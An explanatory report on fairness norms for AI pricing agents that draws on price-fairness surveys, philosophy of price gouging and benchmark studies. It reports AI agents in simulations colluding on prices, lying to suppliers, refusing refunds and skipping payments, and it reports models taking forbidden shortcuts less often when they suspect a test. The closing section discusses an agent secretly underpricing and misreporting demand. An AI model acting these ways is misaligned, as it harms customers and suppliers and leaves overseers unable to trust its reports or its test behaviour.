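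A model's written reasoning doesn't fully explain why it acts, so these motives are uncertain. Developers still have reason to test how an agent behaves under the instruction it will actually receive, and to repeat the test with each new version. A firm that had switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 because the newer model seemed better overall would have got a more collusive agent.

### How much of this was unfair pricing

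The surveys mostly ask whether a seller may raise a price, but most of this misconduct was something other than a price increase. The table sorts the acts and shows whether the dual-entitlement limit on prices would have prevented each one.

| Act | Main objection | Would the price limit prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with rivals to raise prices | Illegal, and unfair if costs have not risen | It would prevent the increase, though not the agreement |
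| Agreeing not to cut prices | Illegal | No |
| Promising a refund and not paying it | Deception | No |
| Openly refusing a refund for a faulty product | Unfair, and possibly illegal | No |
| Inventing a competing quote | Deception | No |
| Keeping goods the supplier forgot to charge for | Dishonest, and possibly illegal | No |

The price limit would have made some cartels pointless. If Opus 4.8 had been selling a drink for $2.00 and its costs hadn't changed, the limit would have kept the price at $2.00 instead of letting it rise 34% to $2.68. It is less clear that the limit would have prevented the $2.15 price floor. If those machines had just opened, they had no earlier price, and even California's emergency rule for new sellers, which allows 50% over cost, would permit $2.25. Cartels can also do harm without exceeding the dual-entitlement limit, by agreeing to keep prices the same when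 costs fall.

A refused refund has the same effect as a price increase, because the customer has paid full price for something that doesn't work. The formula doesn't capture this because it has no term for quality. Survey designers could easily ask about refunds, and would probably find large majorities against a seller who promises a refund and then keeps the money. Public judgments about the treatment of suppliers are harder to establish, because the pricing surveys concern sellers and their customers almost exclusively, and some people may regard a bluff about a rival's quote as ordinary haggling.

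Rules about honesty already cover much of this behaviour. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, although OpenAI's Model Spec forbids lying even when a model is told to maximise profit. Adding a sentence about fairness to its instructions might have helped, but the existing rule was clear enough.

### Agents trained on a moral preference

Training can change how a model sets prices. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They trained a "rational" version to maximise its own payoff and a "moral" version to also weigh what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea taken from Kant.

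Two copies of each version then competed as sellers for 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1, and the first seller's sales were

q₁ = 100 × e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Sellers who each maximised profit in a single round would charge $1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge $1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

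| Pair of sellers | Prompt about long-run profit | Prompt about undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Two unmodified GPT-4o agents | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Two rational agents | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Two moral agents | $1.64 | $1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least under both prompts, but the prompt affected prices as much as the training did. Under the long-run profit prompt, moral training lowered the price by 20 cents, and changing the prompt lowered the moral agents' price by another 20 cents. A firm that buys a morally trained agent and then tells it to consider only profit may undo much of the training's benefit.

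It's also unclear why the moral agents charged less. A Kantian seller asks what would happen if both sellers charged its price. The two sellers would earn the most at the monopoly price of $1.93, so a Kantian preference that considers only the sellers should, taken literally, push prices up. Lu and colleagues nevertheless regard a price below $1.47 as consistent with Kantian morality. Training may have made the agents consider customers too, but the experiment can't show this. Leaving customers out is risky because cooperation between two sellers means high prices, and unmodified GPT-4o agents tend to cooperate too readily in games of this kind.

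A moral agent didn't keep a rational competitor's price down. When the two competed under the long-run prompt, the moral agent charged $1.68 and the rational agent $1.66, both more than two moral agents charged when competing with each other. The moral agent changed its price less often, which let the rational agent keep its own price high.

The experiment does not test dual entitlement, because costs never changed and customers in the formula respond only to current prices. To train an agent to follow that rule, a developer would need examples in which costs and demand change separately. The experiment does suggest that a small set of examples can shift prices, but the evidence is limited to three runs of one simple market.

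### From the simulation to a real shop

Models often recognise that they are in a simulation, which can make them behave worse or better than they would in a real shop. For example, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", but it might have paid if the customers had been real.

More recent models may instead behave well because they suspect they are being tested. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled from the published paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also ordered in small quantities and haggled weakly, and it finished twelfth.

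The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures how much such suspicions can affect behaviour. In a test environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on a single environment unrelated to commerce, but it suggests that good behaviour in an obvious simulation is weaker evidence for newer models than for older ones.

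*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audits, too, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic did not estimate whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse.

Real deployments have so far shown agents losing money more often than exploiting anyone. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run its office shop for about a month, and the shop failed to make a profit. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters talked another vending agent into giving away its entire stock. These cases show that real customers can bargain and cheat in ways that simulated ones may not. They don't establish that real customers make agents behave better, because these agents ran on older models than the simulated cartels did,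 and the office shop's instruction was milder than "do whatever it takes".

The sums involved are also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. In a newer Andon Labs test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, serves grieving people who are short of time, so its prices would be a good place to look for the exploitation that survey respondents condemn most strongly. It had made two sales and lost $503 by early December 2026.

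Until real shops provide more evidence, testers could adapt Vending-Bench to learn much more about fairness. A tester needs only the price of every sale and what the machine's owner paid for each item to calculate the dual-entitlement limit and count the sales above it. A simulated heatwave would add the sudden rise in demand that the benchmark lacks, like the snowstorm in the survey question about snow shovels. The tester could then compare the original instruction with two alternatives, one that adds a written fairness rule and one in which software blocks any price above the limit.

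About 25 runs of each version would have a good chance of detecting a fall in some kind of misconduct from three-quarters of runs to one-third. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104, so all 75 runs would cost $7,800. The version with blocked prices would be the most interesting. Its agent couldn't overcharge anyone or profit from a heatwave, but it would still have orders to do whatever it takes, so it might refuse more refunds and tell its suppliers more lies.

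## Whether public judgments should bind an agent

Concluding that an agent must not charge the storm price because 82% of people called it unfair assumes that firms ought to do what most people consider fair, and no survey can establish that. Kahneman and colleagues wrote that "normative status is not claimed" for their rules, and they used "it is fair" only as shorthand for what a substantial majority of the people they surveyed thought. They also set aside every case in which the usual deal might itself be unjust, so their rule can't show that the usual price of a shovel was fair in the first place.

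### Reasons to give the judgments authority

Customers make plans around what they expect sellers to do. Suppose a customer sees shovels for $20 in October and puts off buying one because the store has never raised its price in winter. If the agent charges her $32 before the storm, relying on the store has cost her $12, and she has a complaint that a driver passing through town doesn't have. But the store could prevent that complaint by posting a sign in October that prices will rise before storms. Reliance therefore supports a duty to give notice more than a limit on the price. An expectation can also be too low to count as a standard. The 1986 respondents expected most mechanics to sell a tourist an unnecessary part, but that doesn't entitle a mechanic to do so.

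Firms also profit from trust. Shoppers fill a basket without checking every price against a rival's, and fewer would if they thought prices depended on how badly they needed something. Kahneman and colleagues cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that trusted suppliers may be able to operate where buyers can't judge quality and the market would otherwise break down. A store that benefits from this trust while breaking the rules that sustain it takes advantage of every store that follows them. This gives a firm a reason to follow the rules even when nobody would find out if it broke them. The reason applies only to sellers who invite such trust, so it binds a neighbourhood shop more than an auction house. It also covers only the rules that trust depends on, and a toy shop that auctions one doll may not lose many customers.

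Whether public judgments should bind an agent also depends on legitimacy. Specialists disagree about whether storm prices are wrong, so developers can't look up the answer. If they follow their own ethics, a few dozen employees will decide how thousands of shops treat their customers, whereas a survey at least consults the people who have to live with the result. But the original respondents spent about ten minutes on the telephone, heard no opposing arguments, and did not know that their answers might one day bind anybody. Many people also distinguish between disapproving of something and wanting to stop it, as New Yorkers did over the table factory's price increase. Developers who want a mandate should therefore ask respondents whether software should be prevented from charging the price. Even without that question, a survey is a more legitimate basis for the agent's norms than the private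 opinion of whoever wrote its instructions.

Customers can avoid a shopkeeper with odd ideas about fairness by going next door, but if an agent is widely used, the shop next door may run it too. That gives developers good reason not to impose a contested ethic. The public's rule is itself contested, since 18% of the Canadian respondents accepted the storm price and opinion in China was about evenly divided. But leaving the rule out isn't neutral, because an agent told only to maximise profit acts on a view that most of the Canadian respondents rejected. The concern about scale therefore supports a default that each firm can see and change, with fixed limits only where nearly everyone agrees.

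### The philosophers' dispute over price gouging

Most people think price gouging is immoral. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) argues that they are largely mistaken. He rejects the common beliefs that laws against price gouging are justified, that it is wrong even where it is legal, and that it reflects badly on the seller's character.

Part of his case is about need. As Kominers and Dworczak quote him, people will pay more for a generator after a disaster cuts off their power because they need it more, not because they are confused. If the price can't rise, the seller can't tell urgent demand from idle demand, and some of the most urgent needs may go unmet. The hardware store could sell its last $20 shovel to someone who wants a spare while a nurse who needs one to get to a night shift goes without.

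A second argument, which philosophers call the non-worseness claim, compares the seller with people who do nothing. Suppose a woman drives forty shovels into town and sells them for $50 each. She has helped forty people who were free to refuse, while her neighbour, who stayed at home, has helped nobody. It seems odd to say that the woman did something wrong if her neighbour did not.

This comparison is less relevant to the hardware store, which will sell its shovels anyway. Its customers are comparing a $32 shovel with a $20 one, not with having no shovel. But the argument does show a gap in the public's rule when applied to the woman with the van. Dual entitlement lets her recover what she paid for the shovels and petrol, but the surveys don't establish what she may charge for her time and the risk of driving through a blizzard. If an agent allowed nothing for these, sellers like her would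 stay at home.

Snyder (2009) replies in *Efficiency, Equity, and Price Gouging* that efficiency is only a means, and that what matters is that everyone has fair access to enough of the goods needed for a minimally flourishing life. According to Michael Giberson's summary of the exchange, Snyder accepts that markets generally allocate resources efficiently, even after a disaster, but objects that when supplies are limited, higher prices give the richest people the best access to them.

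Kominers and Dworczak support part of this reply with economics. What people will pay depends on how much they need a good and also on how much they need the money, so the nurse may be unable to outbid a rich neighbour who wants a spare. They work out when a price slightly below the market level would increase total welfare. Let *Q* be the number of units sold and *p* the market price. Let λ_B and λ_S be the value of an extra dollar to the average buyer and seller, and *G* the total benefit that buyers get from their purchases. Finally, ε_D and ε_S are the percentages by which demand and supply respond to a 1% change in price. Lowering the price helps if

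*Q*(λ_B − λ_S) > [(ε_D + ε_S)/*p*] × *G*.

The left side is the gain from moving one dollar per unit from sellers to buyers, and the right side is the loss from rationing. When the price falls by a dollar, more people want the good and sellers supply less of it, so a fraction (ε_D + ε_S)/*p* of the people who would have bought it miss out, and that fraction of the benefit is lost. The condition is most likely to hold when neither supply nor demand responds much to price, sellers are richer than buyers, the price is far above cost, and poor people need the good too. A storm that hits before anyone can deliver more shovels fits this fairly well, but an ordinary rise in grocery prices doesn't.

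This is still not an endorsement of the public's rule. Kominers and Dworczak point out that cutting the price of hand sanitiser from $50 to $40 saves $10 for everyone who would have paid $50 and does nothing for people who can't afford $40. They expect a better scheme to combine a cheap, rationed option with one at the market price. The store could sell half the shovels for $20 by lottery and the rest at the market price, though most survey respondents would probably condemn the market-price sales.

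Snyder's principle is also a poor match for public opinion. It concerns essential goods, but the public also objects when a store raises the price of apples or auctions a doll. And most people accept a landlord passing on higher costs even when the tenant has to move. Kahneman and colleagues observe that such judgments "do not reflect distributional concerns". A developer can therefore use Snyder's argument to justify only the part of dual entitlement that keeps necessities affordable when supply is fixed.

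### Duties that come from the market itself

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath bases a firm's duties on the reason for letting it seek profit. Competition between profit-seeking firms is supposed to produce an efficient outcome, in which nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019) takes its title from his name for this standard. A firm may therefore compete hard, but it may not profit from conditions that stop markets from working, such as customers' ignorance, pollution that harms others, or a lack of competitors. On this view, public opinion of a price doesn't settle whether a firm may charge it.

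The table applies Heath's and Snyder's principles to cases from the 1986 surveys. These applications are interpretations, since neither philosopher was writing about these cases.

| Case | Public verdict | Heath's principle | Snyder's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store raises the price of shovels after a storm | 82% unfair | Allowed if other shops compete | Wrong if people need shovels and can't afford them |
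| Grocery chain charges more where it has no competitor | 76% unfair | Wrong | Wrong if people can't afford enough food |
| Landlord raises the rent because the tenant is unlikely to move | 91% unfair | Probably wrong, since moving costs protect the landlord from competition | Wrong if the tenant can't afford decent housing |
| Landlord passes on higher costs and the tenant has to move | 75% acceptable | Allowed | Doubtful |
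| Store auctions its last doll | 74% unfair | Probably allowed | No objection |

Heath and the public disagree mainly about whether shops may raise prices when demand exceeds supply. An agent that followed Heath would charge more for shovels when they ran short, provided several shops were competing, because that is how a market is supposed to respond. It would still refuse to mislead customers about earlier prices or to use evidence that a particular person can't go elsewhere.

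Heath's critics doubt that his principle gives firms usable guidance. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, objects that Heath derives duties from perfect competition, which doesn't exist. When some of its conditions are missing, satisfying the others may not produce the most efficient result. So an agent in a town with two hardware stores can't assume that acting as if there were fifty would make the market work better. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, add that Heath's approach would permit significant harms even in a perfect market, and that it demands either too much or too little of firms in real markets.

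Others object that Heath leaves out equality. Blunden (2022), in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*, discusses Abraham Singer's proposal that managers should also have duties to reduce inequality, and suggests a compromise in which those duties apply only when fulfilling them doesn't reduce efficiency. Under that compromise, the store could have a duty to offer unsold shovels cheaply to poorer customers in March, but it probably wouldn't have a duty to keep its price the same before a storm.

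A defender of the public's rule can also answer Heath by appealing to efficiency. Trust helps markets work, so if storm prices destroyed enough of it, a firm that cared only about efficiency would have a reason to avoid them. That depends on how customers react, and the evidence on how long they stay away is mixed.

### What economic information changes

Some public judgments rest on mistakes about how prices work. Jauernig and colleagues cite research in which Americans thought companies' profit margins were about five times as high as they were. In their own experiment, people who believed that only one side gained from a sale rated the higher price or wage about 0.9 points less fair on the seven-point scale. Jauernig and colleagues doubt that such judgments are an adequate basis for policy unless further analysis can justify the inconsistencies in them.

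Correcting this mistake would still leave the mask wholesaler rated as unfair on average, though. About half of the participants who read that case thought only one side gained. Even if that belief caused the whole difference in ratings and nobody held it any longer, the wholesaler's average rating would rise only from 2.88 to about 3.3, which is still on the unfair side of the midpoint.

Elias and colleagues tested the effect of economic information much more directly. In the spring of 2021 they surveyed 7,612 people, 3,830 in Canada and 3,782 in the United States. A research company had chosen them to resemble each country's adult population. Each person read about a sudden rise in demand for a product. In one version, the company multiplied its price by five, and in the other, the government capped the price at the old level. Respondents rated both versions for fairness to customers, fairness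 to the company and moral acceptability, then chose the one they would prefer in their own country and explained why.

Some respondents also read what would happen with and without the cap. In the drug scenario without a cap, the price rises from $200 to $1,000, and 30% of patients get the drug in the first year. The high price attracts competitors, so a year later the price is $300 and 80% of patients get treatment. With the cap, no competitor arrives and 50% get the drug in each year. The treadmill scenario uses the same figures. In the hand sanitiser and moisturiser scenarios, a company ships extra stock to the region with a shortage only if it can charge $20 a bottle instead of $4. Without a cap, 80% of customers can buy some, compared with 50% under the cap.

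| Product | Preferred no cap, consequences not described | Preferred no cap, consequences described |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 11% | 33% |
| Treadmill | 34% | 48% |
| Hand sanitiser | 14% | 46% |
| Hand moisturiser | 22% | 46% |
| All four | 21% | 44% |

Describing the consequences doubled support for letting the price rise. Mentioning that the company's costs had gone up added only 5 percentage points, and mentioning a pandemic made no difference. In December, 2,538 of the same people answered again, this time all with the consequences described. Those who had not seen the consequences in May shifted by about as much as the two groups had differed then.

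The information also made the two sides' moral ratings and reasons more alike. Without it, supporters of the cap wrote mostly about companies taking advantage of customers, while opponents wrote about free markets and supply and demand. People whose view of markets was one standard deviation more favourable were still about 12 points more likely to oppose the cap.

Respondents' choices partly matched their behaviour. In December they could earn an extra dollar if they let the researchers give another dollar to a foundation that campaigns against price controls. In an earlier version of the paper, Elias and colleagues report that about 40% of those who opposed the cap allowed the donation, compared with 30% of those who favoured it.

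The remaining disagreement matters as much as the change. Even after seeing the consequences, 56% still preferred the cap, and they need not have misunderstood anything. If 100 patients need the drug each year, the free price treats 110 over two years, compared with 100 under the cap, but it treats 20 fewer in the first year and charges the rest five times as much. Someone who cares most about patients who are ill now can reasonably prefer the cap. The cap is harder to defend this way in the sanitiser case, because 30 more people in every 100 can buy a bottle without it. But the scenario leaves unclear whether bottles already in the region also go up to $20. If they do, many customers pay $16 more for a bottle they could have bought anyway.

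The information also made the cap seem less morally acceptable by 0.56 standard deviations, but made the company's price increase seem more acceptable by only 0.31. Respondents were choosing a policy for their country, whereas an agent has to decide how one seller should behave. Somebody can oppose price controls and still think less of a shop that charges $20 for sanitiser.

### First reactions or informed judgments

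Whether a firm should rely on people's first reactions or their informed judgments depends on its purpose. Customers at the till have not read a briefing on supply, so their first reactions better predict whether they will be angry. Informed judgments have more authority as a basis for a norm, because an objection that disappears when people learn the facts was based on a mistake about what was happening.

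The choice between first reactions and informed judgments can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent must not do what more than two-thirds of people reject, and asks a person when the verdict is closer. If support for a cap counted as rejection, an agent following first reactions could not make the price increases for the drug, the sanitiser and the moisturiser. An agent following informed judgments would ask a person about all four products, although the drug, at 66.6%, would be less than a tenth of a point below the threshold for prohibition.

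A briefing has to be true of the case at hand. Telling people that high prices attract supply would mislead them about the hardware store, which can't get another shovel before Thursday. A briefing also has to include facts that favour both sides. Elias and colleagues described how many people would get each product but not whether those people were rich or poor, which Snyder would most want respondents to know. A fuller experiment would tell one group about supply, another about who can afford the higher price, and a third about both. The firm shouldn't write any of these briefings itself, for the same reason it shouldn't write descriptions of its own agent's conduct.

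Loaded words can bias respondents even after a careful briefing. In ordinary speech, "price gouging" implies wrongdoing, so Finestone and Kingston, in *Crisis Prices* (2022), define it without assuming that it is wrong. Survey questions should avoid the term and give only the old price and the new one. According to Kominers and Dworczak, Finestone and Kingston also observe that higher prices become more important for attracting supply as a crisis continues. Judgments about the first week of a shortage may therefore be a poor guide to the third month, so respondents should judge the two separately.

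### Majorities and minorities

A well-informed majority can still wrong a minority. Before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, many shops in the American South refused to serve Black customers, and a survey would probably have found that most white residents were in favour. The proposal doesn't prevent this. If a practice harms one customer in ten, and all of those customers but nobody else call it unfair, the agent may go ahead because only 10% object.

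Public judgments should be able to add restrictions but never remove them. Rules against discrimination, deception and danger would apply first, and no survey result could relax them. Developers should also report how many of the people affected by a practice object to it, alongside the figure for everyone. Restrictions can hurt minorities too, however. Holding the price of shovels at $20 is popular, but it may leave the nurse without one. The store could reduce that harm by reserving a few shovels for people with urgent reasons, if it can verify those reasons.

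The closest precedent for taking a machine's ethics from a survey is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018. Players in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a car with failed brakes should kill. They tended to spare larger groups over smaller ones, the young over the old, and people of high social status over people of low status. Awad and other members of the team helped build a system that used players' answers to settle new dilemmas by simulating a vote.

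Critics objected that a preference for saving executives over homeless people is a prejudice to guard against, however many people share it. A German government commission had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not choose between victims by age or sex. In their 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues thought regulators should know what the public wanted so that they could explain any departure from it, but did not propose that regulators simply obey the players.

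Another objection was that the game created some of the preferences it recorded. Players had to choose which group would die and could not say that the car should ignore differences between the groups. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people that option in a 2020 study, most took it. Critics also called the dilemmas unrealistic, because a car is very unlikely to face such a choice or to know a pedestrian's occupation.

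Pricing surveys avoid the last problem, since shops do run short of things and know their own costs, but they share the others. The 1986 questions asked respondents to judge one action without offering a better alternative. Yet nearly everyone in the pandemic survey accepted a limit of one bottle of sanitiser per customer at the usual price. A survey meant to guide an agent should therefore list everything the agent could do, including rationing, and let respondents propose other options.

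### Weaker forms of authority

One option between obeying the public and ignoring it is to treat public judgment as a floor. The agent would never do what a large, informed majority condemns, though its firm could hold it to a higher standard. A floor is predictable and hard to argue away, but it also blocks the exceptional price increase that would have brought in more supply. It suits conduct that people condemn for several independent reasons, such as exploiting one person's dependence. Most of the public objects to that, Heath's principle probably forbids it, and a seller can avoid it without making anyone else much worse off. Jauernig and colleagues describe a model by Guzmán and Munger that could supply the details, in which the stronger side bargains as if the weaker side had a good alternative. The landlord would then charge the rent he had planned before he heard about his tenant's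 new job.

Alternatively, public disapproval could trigger a review by a person. This allows for the public being wrong, but it works only if the reviewer has the time and a reason to say no. For the fashion platform that made 17,000 pricing decisions a day, referring 1% would mean 170 reviews a day. At three minutes each, they would take eight and a half hours, so the reviewer would soon be approving them unread. A store manager whose bonus depends on profit may not be much of a check either.

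Philosophers more often treat common opinion as a starting point. In the method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people compare their verdicts on particular cases with general principles and adjust both until they fit. A developer might begin with the principle that demand never justifies a higher price. But British focus groups accepted higher ride-hailing fares partly because these attract drivers, so the developer revises the principle to allow increases that bring in supply in time to help. The new principle conflicts with the public's verdict in the sanitiser case, where 54% of informed respondents still wanted a cap that would keep the extra bottles away. The developer has to reject one or the other. This process can correct mistakes that a survey would only record. But two careful developers may end up with different rules, and neither can claim that the public chose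 them, so each should publish the verdicts it overruled and explain why.

One could also read the surveys as evidence of what a seller's role requires. People expect a referee to be impartial and a doctor to keep secrets because they share an understanding of those jobs, and anyone who takes such a job accepts its duties. This explains why the same person may auction a painting but not the last doll in a toy shop. This reading also suits an agent that serves many kinds of business, because its duties would depend on whether it was acting as a grocer, a landlord or an auctioneer. But customs can be unjust, as the segregated shops were, and it is unclear which role an agent has when it posts prices like a supermarket and haggles like a rug seller.

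Together, the arguments support different treatment for different conduct. The ban on exploiting a particular customer's dependence has enough support to serve as a minimum standard. Holding the usual price when demand rises is a good default if supply is fixed, as it is for the store before the storm. If a higher price would bring in more goods, public disapproval should lead to a review rather than a ban. Where opinion is divided, as it is about keeping all of a cost saving, the firm may decide for itself.

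### Loyalty to the firm and duties to customers

An agent that holds the price of forty shovels at $20 instead of $32 costs its principal, the store, $480. Without authority to do this, it would be giving away the store's money. A human sales assistant who thought $32 was too much could tell the manager or refuse to work the till, but she couldn't secretly charge $20 and report that shovels were selling badly. The same limits make sense for an agent. It may object or openly decline, but it should not misreport demand or quietly set a lower price, because the owner could then neither correct the agent nor rely on its figures.

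Loyalty to an employer also has limits. An employer can't authorise an assistant to defraud customers, because the right not to be defrauded belongs to the customers. This suggests that a store can waive a fairness norm that only describes conduct most people would admire, but not one that protects something customers can claim as their due.

By that test, the store's owner should not be able to switch off the rules against deceiving customers or exploiting an individual's dependence. The developer would build in those rules and tell firms about them before they buy the agent, so that no owner first learns during a storm that the agent will refuse some instructions. Customers have a weaker claim to the usual price when demand rises, because serious arguments support both sides. The owner should be able to override that default, but only by an explicit instruction that names the goods and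 the highest price allowed. An order to maximise profit would not be enough. The agent would record who gave the instruction and when, so that a customer could complain to the person who made the decision.

Nobody in the transaction except the owner should be able to override the norm. A customer who tells the agent that she is happy to pay $50 may just be desperate, and taking her at her word would defeat the rule against exploiting dependence. The agent shouldn't be able to override the norm either, even if it has a good argument that a higher price would increase total welfare. The argument may well be right, but the agent earns its principal another $480 each time it decides that a higher price is justified, so it should put the argument to the owner. In a large company, the person who approves the exception should not be someone whose bonus depends on the sale.
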